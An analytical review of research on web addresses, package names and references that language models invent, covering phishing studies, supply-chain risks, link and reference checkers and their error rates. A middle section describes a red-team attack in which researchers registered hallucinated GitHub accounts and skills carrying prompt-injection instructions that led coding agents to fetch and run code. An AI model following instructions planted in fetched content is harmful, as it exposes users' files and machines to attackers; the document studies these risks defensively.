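Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, published in July 2025, describes a test of models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The researchers posed as ordinary customers, such as someone who had lost a bookmark, and asked where to log in to 50 brands. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 hostnames (full server names such as `login.bank.example`) on 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand, 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

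Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so its count doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave a bank's real address in 19 answers out of 20 and an invented one in the other, it would be wrong 5% of the time, but half of its distinct domains would be wrong. Netcraft doesn't give the number of answers, so readers can't work out the error rate per question. Netcraft's introduction and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) also wrongly apply the percentages to the 131 hostnames instead of the 97 domains.

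The 29% includes parked domains, which already have an owner and show a placeholder page. Netcraft says that attackers could easily claim many of the unregistered domains, but it doesn't say how many domains were unregistered. It also reports, without giving figures, that the models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global brands. That would fit the models' weaker recall of obscure papers.

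In Netcraft's one example from a live product, the search engine Perplexity was asked for the Wells Fargo login page and put a phishing page (a fake page that collects passwords) at the top. The page was on Google Sites, where anyone can publish under Google's own domain. It already existed, and Perplexity had presumably found it by searching, so the model didn't invent the address.

Attackers can also plant an address for models to find. Netcraft describes another campaign in which attackers promoted a fake cryptocurrency service in tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. At least five programmers copied the malicious code into their own projects, some of which showed signs of being written with AI coding tools.

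### How many domains are open to registration?

*Phantom Squatting* (June 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports a much larger test. Unit 42's software wrote 685,339 prompts about the services of 913 brands and put them to two low-cost models released in April and June 2025. It ran each prompt at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

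The models produced 2.1 million different addresses. Threat databases flagged 13,229 of them (0.61%) as malicious, and Unit 42 classed 809,455 (37%) as leading to nonexistent domains. It says these come down to about 250,000 domains that anyone could register. But its own breakdown of the 809,455 addresses doesn't support that number:

| What the model invented | Share | Addresses | Who could put a page there |
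|---|---|---|---|
| A path on a registered domain | 49.7% | About 402,000 | The domain's owner |
| A subdomain of a registered domain | 39.5% | About 320,000 | Usually only the domain's owner |
| The domain itself | 10.8% | About 87,630 | Anyone who registers it |

An address with an invented path on a registered domain still has a real domain, so half of these addresses are presumably missing pages on real websites. Also, 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains.

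Unit 42 may have counted an address such as `admin.bank-portal.example` as an invented subdomain even when nobody had registered `bank-portal.example`. One of its cases has an address of this form. Counting this way could make the 250,000 figure possible, but it would contradict Unit 42's definition of the subdomain group, which covers only existing domains. On the published breakdown, at most about 88,000 domains are open to registration.

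The 37% rate is also weak evidence about ordinary use. Unit 42 deliberately exploited known weaknesses, such as the tendency of models to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal marketplace's campaigns, which a customer would have no reason to want. Unit 42 also discarded every response in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know, so declining to answer didn't lower a model's rate. The rates for the two models differed a lot, at 45% and 28%. The rate was 43% at the highest temperature and 33–35% at the other two.

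Unit 42 describes the 13,229 malicious addresses as invented too, but models may have memorised some of them. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) reports that when models released in 2024 answered ordinary-looking requests, an average of 4.24% of the code they wrote contained malicious addresses. It links these addresses to scam sites in the training data.

Unit 42 rules out memorisation on the grounds that both of its models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains. It gives no registration dates for the 13,229 addresses, though, and one domain in its own case studies dates from April 1, 2025, two months before the second model's release. (Training data usually ends some months before a release, so the models probably hadn't seen that particular domain.)

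### Did the criminals get the names from a model?

Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains to see whether anybody would register them. On March 8, 2026, its models produced 13 addresses on a domain that resembled the online marketplace of a national postal service. Both models produced the domain, even at the lowest temperature. On March 31, somebody registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace. The fake shop collected card details and national identity data, diverted bank transfers, and let its operator relay victims' one-time passwords. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day.

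The criminals had built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant, which left a project folder among the files. Unit 42 infers that the criminals and its own researchers both arrived at the domain through a model's prediction of a likely name. But the session logs, as Unit 42 describes them, record the criminals using the assistant only to copy the real shop and write the software behind the fake one, with no request to a model for a domain name.

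Unit 42 describes five other cases and partly hides the names:

| Target | End of the domain name | Time from the models' answer to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Postal marketplace | Hidden | 23 days |
| Postal delivery service | `post-app.com` | 51 days |
| Sports betting company | `-login.com` | 45 days |
| Another betting company | `-es.org` | 40 days |
| European bank | `empresas.com` | 35 days (a re-registration) |
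| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | `business.com` | Registered 11 months earlier |

Unit 42's summary gives a range of 18 to 51 days, although the shortest wait among these cases is 23.

Most of these names add an ordinary word or abbreviation to a brand, a trick known as combosquatting. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) cites a long-term study of it from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A criminal imitating a bank's business portal could easily think of adding "business" to the bank's name without a model.

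In the Emirati bank case, somebody registered the domain to steal the logins of company administrators, and the campaign had run for almost a year before Unit 42's models produced the same name. Unit 42 treats this as proof that models and criminals produce the same names independently. That seems right, but it also weakens the other cases, because a criminal who registers a name after a model produces it may have chosen it without using a model.

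Some matches are likely by chance, because criminals register so many domains. In a four-week experiment, Koide, Fukushi and colleagues' *PhishReplicant* (2023) detected 3,498 domains that attackers had acquired, and attackers used 2,821 of them for phishing within a month. These were all of one type, with no brand name in the domain, so the total number of phishing domains must have been higher. A watch list of tens of thousands of plausible names would probably match a few new phishing domains even if no criminal had ever asked a model for an address.

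Like Churilov, Unit 42 had no comparison list of plausible names that no model had suggested, so it couldn't rule this out. It also doesn't say how many of the watched names were registered. It describes five later registrations, or about one in 17,500 of the 87,630 addresses, far below the 1.1% that Churilov found for invented package names over six months. This is a lower limit, because Unit 42 may have found more cases than it published.

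If a model gives a bank's customer the address of a phishing site, a customer who follows the link ends up there regardless of how the criminal chose the name. But Unit 42 doesn't identify anyone who reached one of these sites through a model.

*AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, overstates Unit 42's findings. It classifies them as harm that has already occurred, including credential theft, because criminals have built and used phishing kits. The kits are real, but Unit 42 doesn't trace any theft to a model's answer.

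Both companies recommend the kind of service they sell. Netcraft argues that brands can't protect themselves by registering invented names first, since models will always produce new variations, and recommends monitoring and takedowns instead. Unit 42 recommends watching for registrations of predicted names. It reasons that a new domain gets past blocklists because it has no history of abuse, which is true of every new phishing domain, whether or not a model invented its name.

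### Invented addresses inside program code

Code written by models can also contain web addresses, which the program contacts whenever it runs. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) gave 439,138 prompts based on programmers' questions to four models that are now old (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1) and checked whether the external components in the answers existed.

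A stranger couldn't have taken over most of the broken addresses. Between 13% and 23% of the outside files and services were missing from servers that existed, while only 1.7–3.4% of the domains were available to register or buy. The available domains included expired ones that the models hadn't invented. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave `camanjs.com`, which was for sale but had once been the home of a JavaScript package that still has about 430 downloads a week.

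Invented accounts on GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code, were more common, at 6–18%. The models did worst with plugins that build and test software automatically. Between 70% and 96% of those they recommended didn't exist, and anyone could register 15–35% of the missing plugins' GitHub accounts.

Li and Gao also found that a stranger can sometimes put a file at an invented path on a real domain. Many web pages load scripts from a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that keeps copies of popular files. Some CDNs serve files directly from npm packages, so the address includes the package name, as in `cdn.example/package-name/script.js`. If a model invents the package name, the link fails until somebody publishes a package under that name on npm. The CDN then serves the new package's file from the same address. Anyone who visits a page with that link runs the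 stranger's script, even though the programmer never installed the package.

The four models invented 24, 37, 184 and 200 packages in such addresses, with the higher numbers from the Llama models. Programmers would probably notice many of them, because an unclaimed name causes an error the first time someone tests the page. The risk is greater if a stranger has already claimed the name, or if the page appears to work without the missing script.

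The four models rarely invented the same names. The overlap averaged 0.7% for domains and 1% for GitHub accounts, so an attacker who registered a name from one model would seldom reach users of another. An experiment with AI agents showed that models agree much more when people ask them about the same named project.

### Why an agent runs more risk than a reader

A person who opens a phishing page usually still has to type a password, download a file or run a program before any harm is done, which gives them a chance to notice something odd. Unit 42 points out that there may be no such pause when an agent opens the page. An agent can write an address, open it and act on what it finds there, and its user may never see the address.

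When an agent opens a web page, the page's text enters the model's input along with the user's request. An attacker can put instructions for the agent in that text, a technique called *prompt injection*, and the model may follow them. If the agent can run commands and read the user's files, it may send those files to the attacker or install malware.

Spira and colleagues demonstrated this attack in July 2026 and called it "adversarial HalluSquatting". They registered an account and a repository on GitHub, and several skills on ClawHub, a marketplace of add-ons for AI assistants, but no web domains.

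Programmers often ask a coding assistant to download a project by its name alone, but the GitHub address also includes the owner's account name. For ten popular projects created in 2025, six models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2013–2018. In 27% of the answers about the newer projects, the account didn't exist and anyone could have registered it.

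The researchers chose one such account for a popular project that lets AirPods work fully with other companies' devices. They filled it with a harmless copy of the project, and their skills were harmless copies too. According to their ethics statement, they added malicious instructions only to copies on their own machines, although another passage says they briefly put them in the GitHub repository. These are the results for attacks that tried to run code:

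| Assistant | Model | Fetched the researchers' version | Fetched it and ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 40% |
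| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The six coding assistants fetched the GitHub project, while OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw installed a skill. The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. For example, 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 59%. The coding tests used only one project, of the recent kind least covered by models' training data. A programmer who pastes in the full address avoids the problem. The paper's title mentions botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but the researchers didn't build one and don't report any real victims.

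An agent can still stop the attack after choosing the wrong address. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex read the skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused to run them. Searching the web first helped more. In a separate test on Cursor CLI, the assistant got 93.4% of the addresses right when it searched before downloading and 0.9% when it didn't. It skipped the search about a third of the time, though this varied with the model and the wording of the request. Search was also less reliable when a project's name clashed with another's.

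### How the vendors replied

Spira and colleagues reported the problem to the companies between February and May 2026, and most of them declined to treat it as a security flaw in their own products. GitHub said creating repositories under available names was expected behaviour and the risk came from the models and assistants. Anthropic said its programme excluded hallucinations and the assistants were other companies' products. OpenAI and xAI also called the report out of scope for their bug bounty programmes, though xAI's safety team later replied in general terms that it was processing reports of this kind.

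Cursor's programme excludes cases where a user asks the assistant to fetch an untrusted repository. OpenClaw treats a skill as trusted once the user installs it. Neither reply quite fits the experiment, because the user asked for a genuine project or skill and the assistant fetched something else.

NanoClaw replied that its design had worked as intended by keeping the attack inside a container, a closed-off part of the computer. The container protects the rest of the machine, but NanoClaw acknowledges that anyone who gains access to an agent can take all the data the agent can reach.

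Google filed a bug report for its product team to evaluate, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub, the most receptive, agreed that invented names were a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones and having assistants search before installing a skill. It also said its automated security checks would block malicious skills. The experiment didn't test those checks because the published skills were harmless, but Spira and colleagues cite other research that found such checks easy to bypass.

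## How well do automatic link and reference checkers work?

Link checkers can remove most links to missing pages from a model's answers, but they cannot classify 10–20% of links and they miss some invented ones. Reference checkers catch many fabricated papers but also flag real ones. If one reference in a hundred is fabricated, roughly five of every six references flagged by a checker that classifies 95% of references correctly will be real.

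### A link checker, step by step

Rao and colleagues released their link checker, urlhealth, as a free Python package. It has 83 lines of code and doesn't use a language model. PyPI's *urlhealth* page gives the procedure:

1. Ask the server for the page's headers only (a HEAD request). The reply includes the status code but not the page's text. If the code is 403, 405 or 501, the server may be objecting to this kind of request, so ask for the whole page instead.
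2. If the code is 200, return `LIVE`.
3. If the code is 404, look up the address in the Wayback Machine. If there is a saved copy, return `DEAD` and the copy's address. If there isn't, return `LIKELY_HALLUCINATED`.
4. For any other code, or if the connection fails, return `UNKNOWN`.

The example below uses the four links from the street-tree answer, a journal article on a site that blocks robots, and the invented domain `schoolshade.example`. It assumes that the Wayback Machine saved the pavement survey.

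| Link | What the checker finds | Verdict | What the verdict misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade map | 200 | `LIVE` | Nothing |
| Pavement survey | 404, saved copy | `DEAD` | Nothing, and the reader gets the copy |
| Ministry guidance | 404, no copy | `LIKELY_HALLUCINATED` | Nothing |
| Energy agency page | 200 | `LIVE` | The page doesn't mention trees |
| Journal article | 403 | `UNKNOWN` | The article may be sound |
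| `schoolshade.example` | No such domain | `UNKNOWN` | The model invented the domain |

The last verdict is an odd one. An invented domain is the kind of fabricated link that a stranger can take over, yet urlhealth puts it in the same category as a blocked journal article. A checker could easily separate the two, because a failed name lookup and a 403 are different events. (The `LIKELY_HALLUCINATED` verdict also has the archive rule's weakness, since nobody may have saved a real page before it vanished.)

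### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues gave three models urlhealth as a tool they could call while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search the web and check links in the same turn. Google's interface didn't allow this, so Gemini 2.5 Pro searched and answered first, then checked its links in a second turn.

In this table, a broken link is one that returned a 404, with or without a saved copy:

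| Model | Broken without the tool | Broken in final answers | Broken among all links proposed | Unknown among all links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The paper's main result is the drop from the first column of percentages to the second. Its detailed table counts every link that a model proposed, which should include links the model later dropped. The two sets of figures are consistent for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, which proposed some broken links, received the verdicts and removed most of the bad ones.

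Claude's figures are hard to reconcile. It proposed 7,985 links, of which 0.5%, or about 40, were broken. In its final answers, 0.8% of links were broken, so even if all 40 remained, those answers contained at most about 5,000 links. Claude would have had to drop about 3,000 links, none of them broken. Rounding could reduce the 3,000 to about 1,600, which is still implausible.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its paragraph about final responses quotes rates from the detailed table, so it is unclear which links each figure covers. Even on the least favourable reading, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0% to 2.4%, a large improvement.

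It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the checker. The rates without the tool appear to come from the earlier ExpertQA run, which took its links from the search tools' records rather than from the answers, so some of the fall may come from counting a different set of links. A second run with the same instructions but no checker would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report one. Gemini's result is the most convincing of the three because its number of links hardly changed (10.7 per question before, 9.7 after).

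A checker also doesn't help if the model keeps using the links it flags. In a preliminary run, the smaller gpt-5-nano called urlhealth and then proposed the flagged links again, in one case for 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were broken, and 48 of the links it kept were probably fabricated. Software outside the model could prevent this by deleting every flagged link. Yelp's software checks its chatbot's links in a similar way. Deleting a link would leave the claim without a source, but the reader could see that the source was missing.

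### The links that a checker can't classify

The headline rates don't count `UNKNOWN` links as broken, although these made up 10–20% of the total. When Rao and colleagues ran urlhealth on links from the earlier ExpertQA run, about a fifth came back as `UNKNOWN`. Of these, 56% had returned a 403 error, 26% had returned a 429, and 12% had failed to connect.

In the browser audit of 600 such links, 32% opened normally, 57% led to a paywall or other block on a working site, and 11% were dead. The share of dead links was 8.5% for Claude, 11% for GPT-5.1 and 13.5% for Gemini. If the unknown links in the correction experiment were similar, they would add 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to each model's rate of dead links. The rate in the final answers was then probably about 1.5–3%, rather than under 1% as the paper's abstract states.

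A checker that treated every error as a fabrication would do much more harm. It would have labeled all 5,898 unknown links in that run fabricated, though about 5,250 were live or blocked. That is 18% of all the links checked.

If a checker counted 403 errors as dead links, most of the links it wrongly rejected would be to academic sources. The sites that returned the most 403s were ScienceDirect, MDPI, ResearchGate and Oxford University Press's journals. Depending on the model, these errors affected 10–22% of links in chemistry and 3–9% in law. A model that cited journal articles would therefore appear to fabricate more links than one that cited blogs, and a model that had to replace every failed link would probably start to favour sites that allow automated requests.

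A blocked link could still be fabricated. For articles with a DOI, a checker can get around the block by querying the DOI system instead of the publisher's site. İlter's audit of survey papers did this by looking up the title registered for each DOI and comparing it with the cited title. This comparison also exposes a DOI that belongs to a different paper.

### Error pages that return a success code

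Checkers can also make the opposite error and accept a missing page as live. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) tested for this in October 2026 by requesting random 16-character paths on about 1,500 websites. No page could have existed at these addresses, but 13.1% of the sites that replied returned a 200 status code. On roughly one site in eight, urlhealth would therefore report any path a model invented as `LIVE`.

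Sites that return a 200 for every address are a bigger problem when a model can keep proposing links until the tool accepts one, because the invented links that pass will tend to be on those sites. Rao and colleagues don't report opening the `LIVE` links to check their content, so we don't know how many of these invented links passed in their experiment.

Zhang also requested 4,795 addresses that older AI systems had cited in answers to ExpertQA questions. Experts had judged that these sources supported the answers, so the pages had existed. Status codes alone identified 11.8% as dead. The figure rose to 16.0% when Zhang also counted error pages, unrelated pages and parked domains that returned a 200 status code.

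Programs that read a page to see whether it supports a claim have a wider problem, because the page they receive may lack its main content. This was true of 20.9% of the ordinary pages and cited sources that returned a 200 to a simple request. Some were empty frames that needed a browser to run scripts to fill them in, and others were robot tests or block notices. A language model classified the pages, and a closer review of a sample suggests that it was somewhat too strict.

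If a link returns a 200 status code but the page has no usable content, a program that mistakes the page for the source will conclude that the source has changed. When Zhang accepted every page that returned a 200, 21.9% of the sources that had supported a claim no longer seemed to support it. Excluding pages without usable content reduced this to 5.8%.

Fairly simple tests catch most of these pages. Zhang's best combination flags a response if any of these is true:

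- The site redirected a request for a specific page to its home page.
- The response resembles what the site returns for a random path.
- The page has fewer than 930 characters of text.

This caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. The sample included some of the random paths, and without them it caught 79%. The tests for length and resemblance need the page's text, which urlhealth doesn't get when it requests only the headers.

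Opening every page in an automated browser took about 20 seconds per page, compared with under 2 for a simple request, and sites sometimes blocked the browser too. Using the browser only for the one-fifth of pages that the simple tests flagged produced about as much usable content in less than a third of the time.

### How a reference checker works

References often have no link, so a checker has to look for the work itself. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) does this in three steps. The software first finds the reference list in a PDF and splits it into separate entries. A small trained model then labels the parts of each entry, such as the title, authors and year. Finally, the software compares the title with those in a database and flags the reference if none is close enough. This takes 7–35 seconds per paper on an ordinary laptop.

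Sakai and colleagues match titles because writers often shorten authors' names to initials or "et al." and abbreviate the names of journals. The comparison has to be *fuzzy*, meaning that it tolerates small differences, or every typing error would look like a fabrication. A common method is to count the single-character changes that would turn one title into the other:

> similarity = 1 − changes ÷ length of the longer title

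HalluCiteChecker accepts a reference if the similarity between its title and a title in the database is 0.9 or more. Suppose the database contains "Street trees and summer temperatures in European cities", and a model invents a paper with the same title but with "winter" instead of "summer". Only four of the 55 characters differ, so the similarity is 0.93 and the invented paper passes.

Suppose the database lists the real paper with the subtitle ": a field study", and an author citing it leaves the subtitle out. The similarity is 0.79, so the checker flags a real reference. A lower cutoff would accept this reference but also let through more fabricated ones.

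İlter's audit uses a cutoff of 0.85 with extra rules for both cases. Every long word in the cited title must have a close counterpart in the database's title, so "winter" would fail. A title can also match just the part of another title before or after a colon, so the missing subtitle wouldn't prevent a match.

Other checkers combine several details into one score. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) gives 60% of the weight to the title, 25% to the authors and 15% to the journal. A reference with a real title, the right journal and completely invented authors would score 75 out of 100 and could pass, depending on the cutoff.

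Even a perfect match doesn't prove that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar for unmatched references and found that a growing number already appear in other papers' reference lists, although they can't be linked to any real publication. Someone checking carelessly would take those lists as confirmation that the publication exists.

References that mix details of real works are also hard to catch. İlter's first automated pass reported 49 references as missing or attached to the wrong identifier, but these included only five of the 13 fabricated references. The other eight resembled real titles closely enough to count as partial matches. Nine of the 13 were distorted versions of real works, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine. İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

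### Five checkers on the same references

Badalova and Mayr published a comparison of five free tools in July 2026. They ran the tools on three documents with 104 references, of which they had confirmed 71 as sound and 33 as having problems.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
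| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, and HalRef flagged three quarters. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems.

Badalova and Mayr blame errors in reading references from PDFs, sensitivity to formatting, gaps in the databases, and limits on how often a program can query them. HalluCiteChecker, for example, looks only in its own copies of arXiv and two collections for computing and computational linguistics, so it will flag a sound reference to a history book. But better coverage wouldn't fix everything, since the tool described in *CheckIfExist* (2026) queries three much larger databases (Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) and still flagged almost half of the sound references.

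A refused query is especially easy to mishandle, because a program may treat it as if no record had been found. İlter's audit puts references it couldn't check in a separate category, like urlhealth's `UNKNOWN`.

The comparison covers only 104 references, 65 of them from one document. The problem references also included real works with a wrong DOI or venue, so the table doesn't show how well the tools detect completely fabricated references.

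### Why tests on generated references flatter the checkers

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (*CiteAudit*, 2026) tested their own checker and seven other systems on a much larger scale. Their checker uses language models to search the web for each reference, then scholarly sources such as Google Scholar if the web search fails. Another model compares the results with the reference. The title must match word for word, but the model allows for initials, shortened author lists and publication dates that differ by up to two years. It must reject a match if the only evidence is another paper's reference list. This rule addresses the problem that Zhao and colleagues found.

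Yuan and colleagues used two sets of references, one with fakes they made by altering details of 2,500 real references, and the other with 467 faulty references from actual manuscripts.

| Checker | Fakes caught, generated set | Fakes caught, real cases | Honest references flagged, generated set | Honest references flagged, real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own | 97.1% | 95.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
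| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 72.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 74.7% | 93.8% | 26.2% |

Rao and colleagues cite accuracies of 97% on generated references and 90% on real cases for CiteAudit's checker. The current version of the CiteAudit paper gives 96.6% and 94.9%, a much smaller drop. However, the share of flagged references that were actually fake fell from 94.7% to 74.9%, mostly because fakes made up 41% of the generated set and only 14% of the real one.

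GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged almost half of the honest references from real manuscripts, but none of the 3,586 in the generated set. Yuan and colleagues say the results on the two sets are consistent, citing a statistical test in which GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both. But that test leaves out the honest references, where the results differ most.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 checkers on references with 14 kinds of error and found a similarly wide range of false alarm rates. The simplest checker, which only tested whether the DOI worked, flagged 4% of valid references but caught 22% of the fakes, partly because many references have no DOI. DeepSeek V3.2, without looking anything up, caught 91% of the fakes but also flagged 70% of the valid references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught the same share of fakes and flagged 15% of the valid references. Most of the models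 tended to wrongly flag papers published after their training data ended.

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of fake references, up from 84% without it, but its false alarms also rose, from 41% to 48%. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tends to flag a reference as soon as one database has no record of it.

The researchers got much better results by running a rule-based program first and passing only the uncertain cases to a model. This combination caught up to 99% of fakes with about 4% false alarms, but they treat that as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. They also found that the ranking of the checkers depends on whether a real paper with the wrong venue counts as hallucinated, which conferences haven't agreed on.

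### How many honest references would a checker flag?

In all of these tests, fabricated references were far more common than they are in published papers. To see why this matters, assume that 1% of 10,000 references are fabricated. That makes 100 fakes and 9,900 honest references. Suppose a checker performs as CiteAudit's did on real cases, catching 95.1% of fakes and flagging 5.2% of honest references:

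> fakes caught = 100 × 0.951 ≈ 95
>
> honest references flagged = 9,900 × 0.0516 ≈ 511

The checker flags 606 references, and only 95 of them (16%) are fabricated. The others have worse ratios:

| Checker | Fakes caught | Honest references flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own | 95 | 511 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91 | 1,525 | 6% |
| Hallucinator | 88 | 3,904 | 2% |
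| RefChecker | 97 | 5,020 | 2% |

The last two rows are rough, because they rest on Badalova and Mayr's 104 references.

The share of correct flags depends much more here on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate. If CiteAudit's checker caught every fake reference, that share would rise only from 16% to about 16.4%. The checker would have to flag fewer than about 1% of real references for half of its flags to be correct.

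For a paper with 50 real references, a 5.2% false-alarm rate means two or three wrong flags on average. If the errors were independent, a conference that rejected every paper with a flag would reject more than nine in ten papers whose references are all real. In practice the errors probably cluster in papers with unusual formatting or obscure sources, so somewhat fewer papers would be affected.

The fabrication rate in published papers is usually below 1%. At the 0.14% rate İlter found in survey papers, only about one in 40 flags would be correct.

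The same checker would be very useful on references that a model writes without search. If half of them are fabricated, as in GhostCite's test of 13 models, about 95% of the flags would be correct. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a similar result. A second model with web search rechecked 75 model-written references that the paper's automated check had classed as hallucinated, and found only eight to be real.

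A checker's flag is good evidence of fabrication when the reference comes from a chatbot's reading list, but in a published paper it is only a reason to look the work up. ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, ran an automated checker on its submissions and rejected papers in which it confirmed fabricated references. According to Kim and colleagues, the conference also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

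## Is a package or domain safe once a check shows that it exists?

An existence check doesn't show that a package or domain is safe. It blocks invented package names that nobody has registered, but those can't deliver malware because there is nothing to install. Once a stranger registers an invented name, the package can carry malware, and the check will pass it because it exists.

Churilov found that people registered about 1% of invented names within six months. Suppose a model invents 100 package names and one of them now has an owner:

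| | 99 names without an owner | 1 name with an owner |
|---|---|---|
| **No check** | The installer reports an error | The installer fetches the stranger's package |
| **Existence check** | The programmer gets a warning first | The installer fetches the stranger's package |

The check stops 99 of the 100 names, but the stranger's package arrives either way. At the moment of installation the check adds almost no protection, because `pip` and npm already look up every name and stop if they can't find it. (The stranger's package may turn out to be harmless.)

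Churilov found that models still suggest the names of some malicious packages that PyPI has removed. An existence check would block those names today, but it would have passed them while the malware was available.

### What the check is still good for

An invented package can break a build, and a programmer or coding agent then has to work out why. A quick lookup avoids that wasted work.

The check can also prevent a later attack, because someone may register an unowned name next month. If someone had looked up `react-codeshift` when a model first wrote it, they could have removed it before it spread to hundreds of code repositories. For the same reason, a check made last month doesn't show who owns the name now.

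The check also reduces the number of names to inspect, though not by much with a good model. If 4% of the package names in a model's answers are invented, the check removes about 40 of every 1,000. At Churilov's registration rate, roughly one in 2,000 of the remaining names would be an invented name that somebody had registered. This estimate assumes that registered names come up as often as other invented names, and it leaves out names that people registered before the test. With a small model that invents a quarter of its names, the check would remove 250 of every 1,000.

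A second check therefore has to find very rare cases without flagging many ordinary packages.

### Judging a package by its public record

Raj and Sahu built a second check of this kind for *Names Can Hurt*, published in August 2026. Their detector works as follows:

1. Extract the package names from the import lines and install commands in the model's code.
2. Look up each name on PyPI.
3. If PyPI doesn't have the name, look for it in a list of 24 known import names, such as `cv2` for the package `opencv-python`. If it is there, check the real package instead. Otherwise, flag the name.
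4. If PyPI has the name, give the package's public record to a classifier, which decides whether the package looks fake.

The detector uses its list of import names only for names missing from PyPI, so if an attacker registers `cv2`, that package goes to the classifier. If the detector checked the list first, it would mistake the attacker's package for the real one.

The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote. It uses eight features of the name, such as its length and similarity to popular names, and two from the PyPI record: the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. The two PyPI features provide 82% of its signal.

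When the detector flags a package, the system asks the model to try again and, if that fails, passes the task to a larger model. Raj and Sahu tested the system on 300 prompts, about a third of which they wrote to provoke invented names. Llama 3.1 8B gave 186 answers with nothing flagged on the first try. A retry fixed another 28, and Llama 3.3 70B fixed 14 more, bringing the total to 228 (76%). Even after a retry, the smaller model failed on 0–10% of routine prompts and 40–73% of those written to provoke invented names.

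The 76% measures how often the detector flagged nothing, which isn't the same as how often the code was safe. Across all runs, half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so an existence check would have passed them. But many of these flags look like false alarms. Besides the import name `pil`, the flagged names include `haystack`, the old name of a real project, and `taskgraph`, which Raj and Sahu note is a Mozilla project. They didn't audit the flagged packages, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

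In a separate test, the classifier's F1 scores ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fakes caught, and 1 is perfect. These scores are uncertain because each test set contained only 2 to 12 fakes, and for two of the sets the confidence interval ran from 0 to 1. A simple rule that flags any package with no listed maintainer or no GitHub link did just as well, averaging 0.99 against the classifier's 0.98.

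Raj and Sahu also don't explain how they decided which names in their data were fake. If most of the fake names were missing from PyPI, that is why they had no maintainers or links, and the scores are weak evidence about fake names that someone has registered.

Both of the classifier's main features have problems. PyPI's public data usually shows no maintainers even for real projects, and an attacker can add a GitHub link to a package's record in seconds. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who write convincing records. They also expect the classifier to flag legitimate new packages for months after publication.

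*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) uses a package's age instead. Its detector looks for packages less than 180 days old that also have a single release, no named author or almost no description. It gives each one a probability of being fake, so a company can send doubtful packages for review and block only those most likely to be fake.

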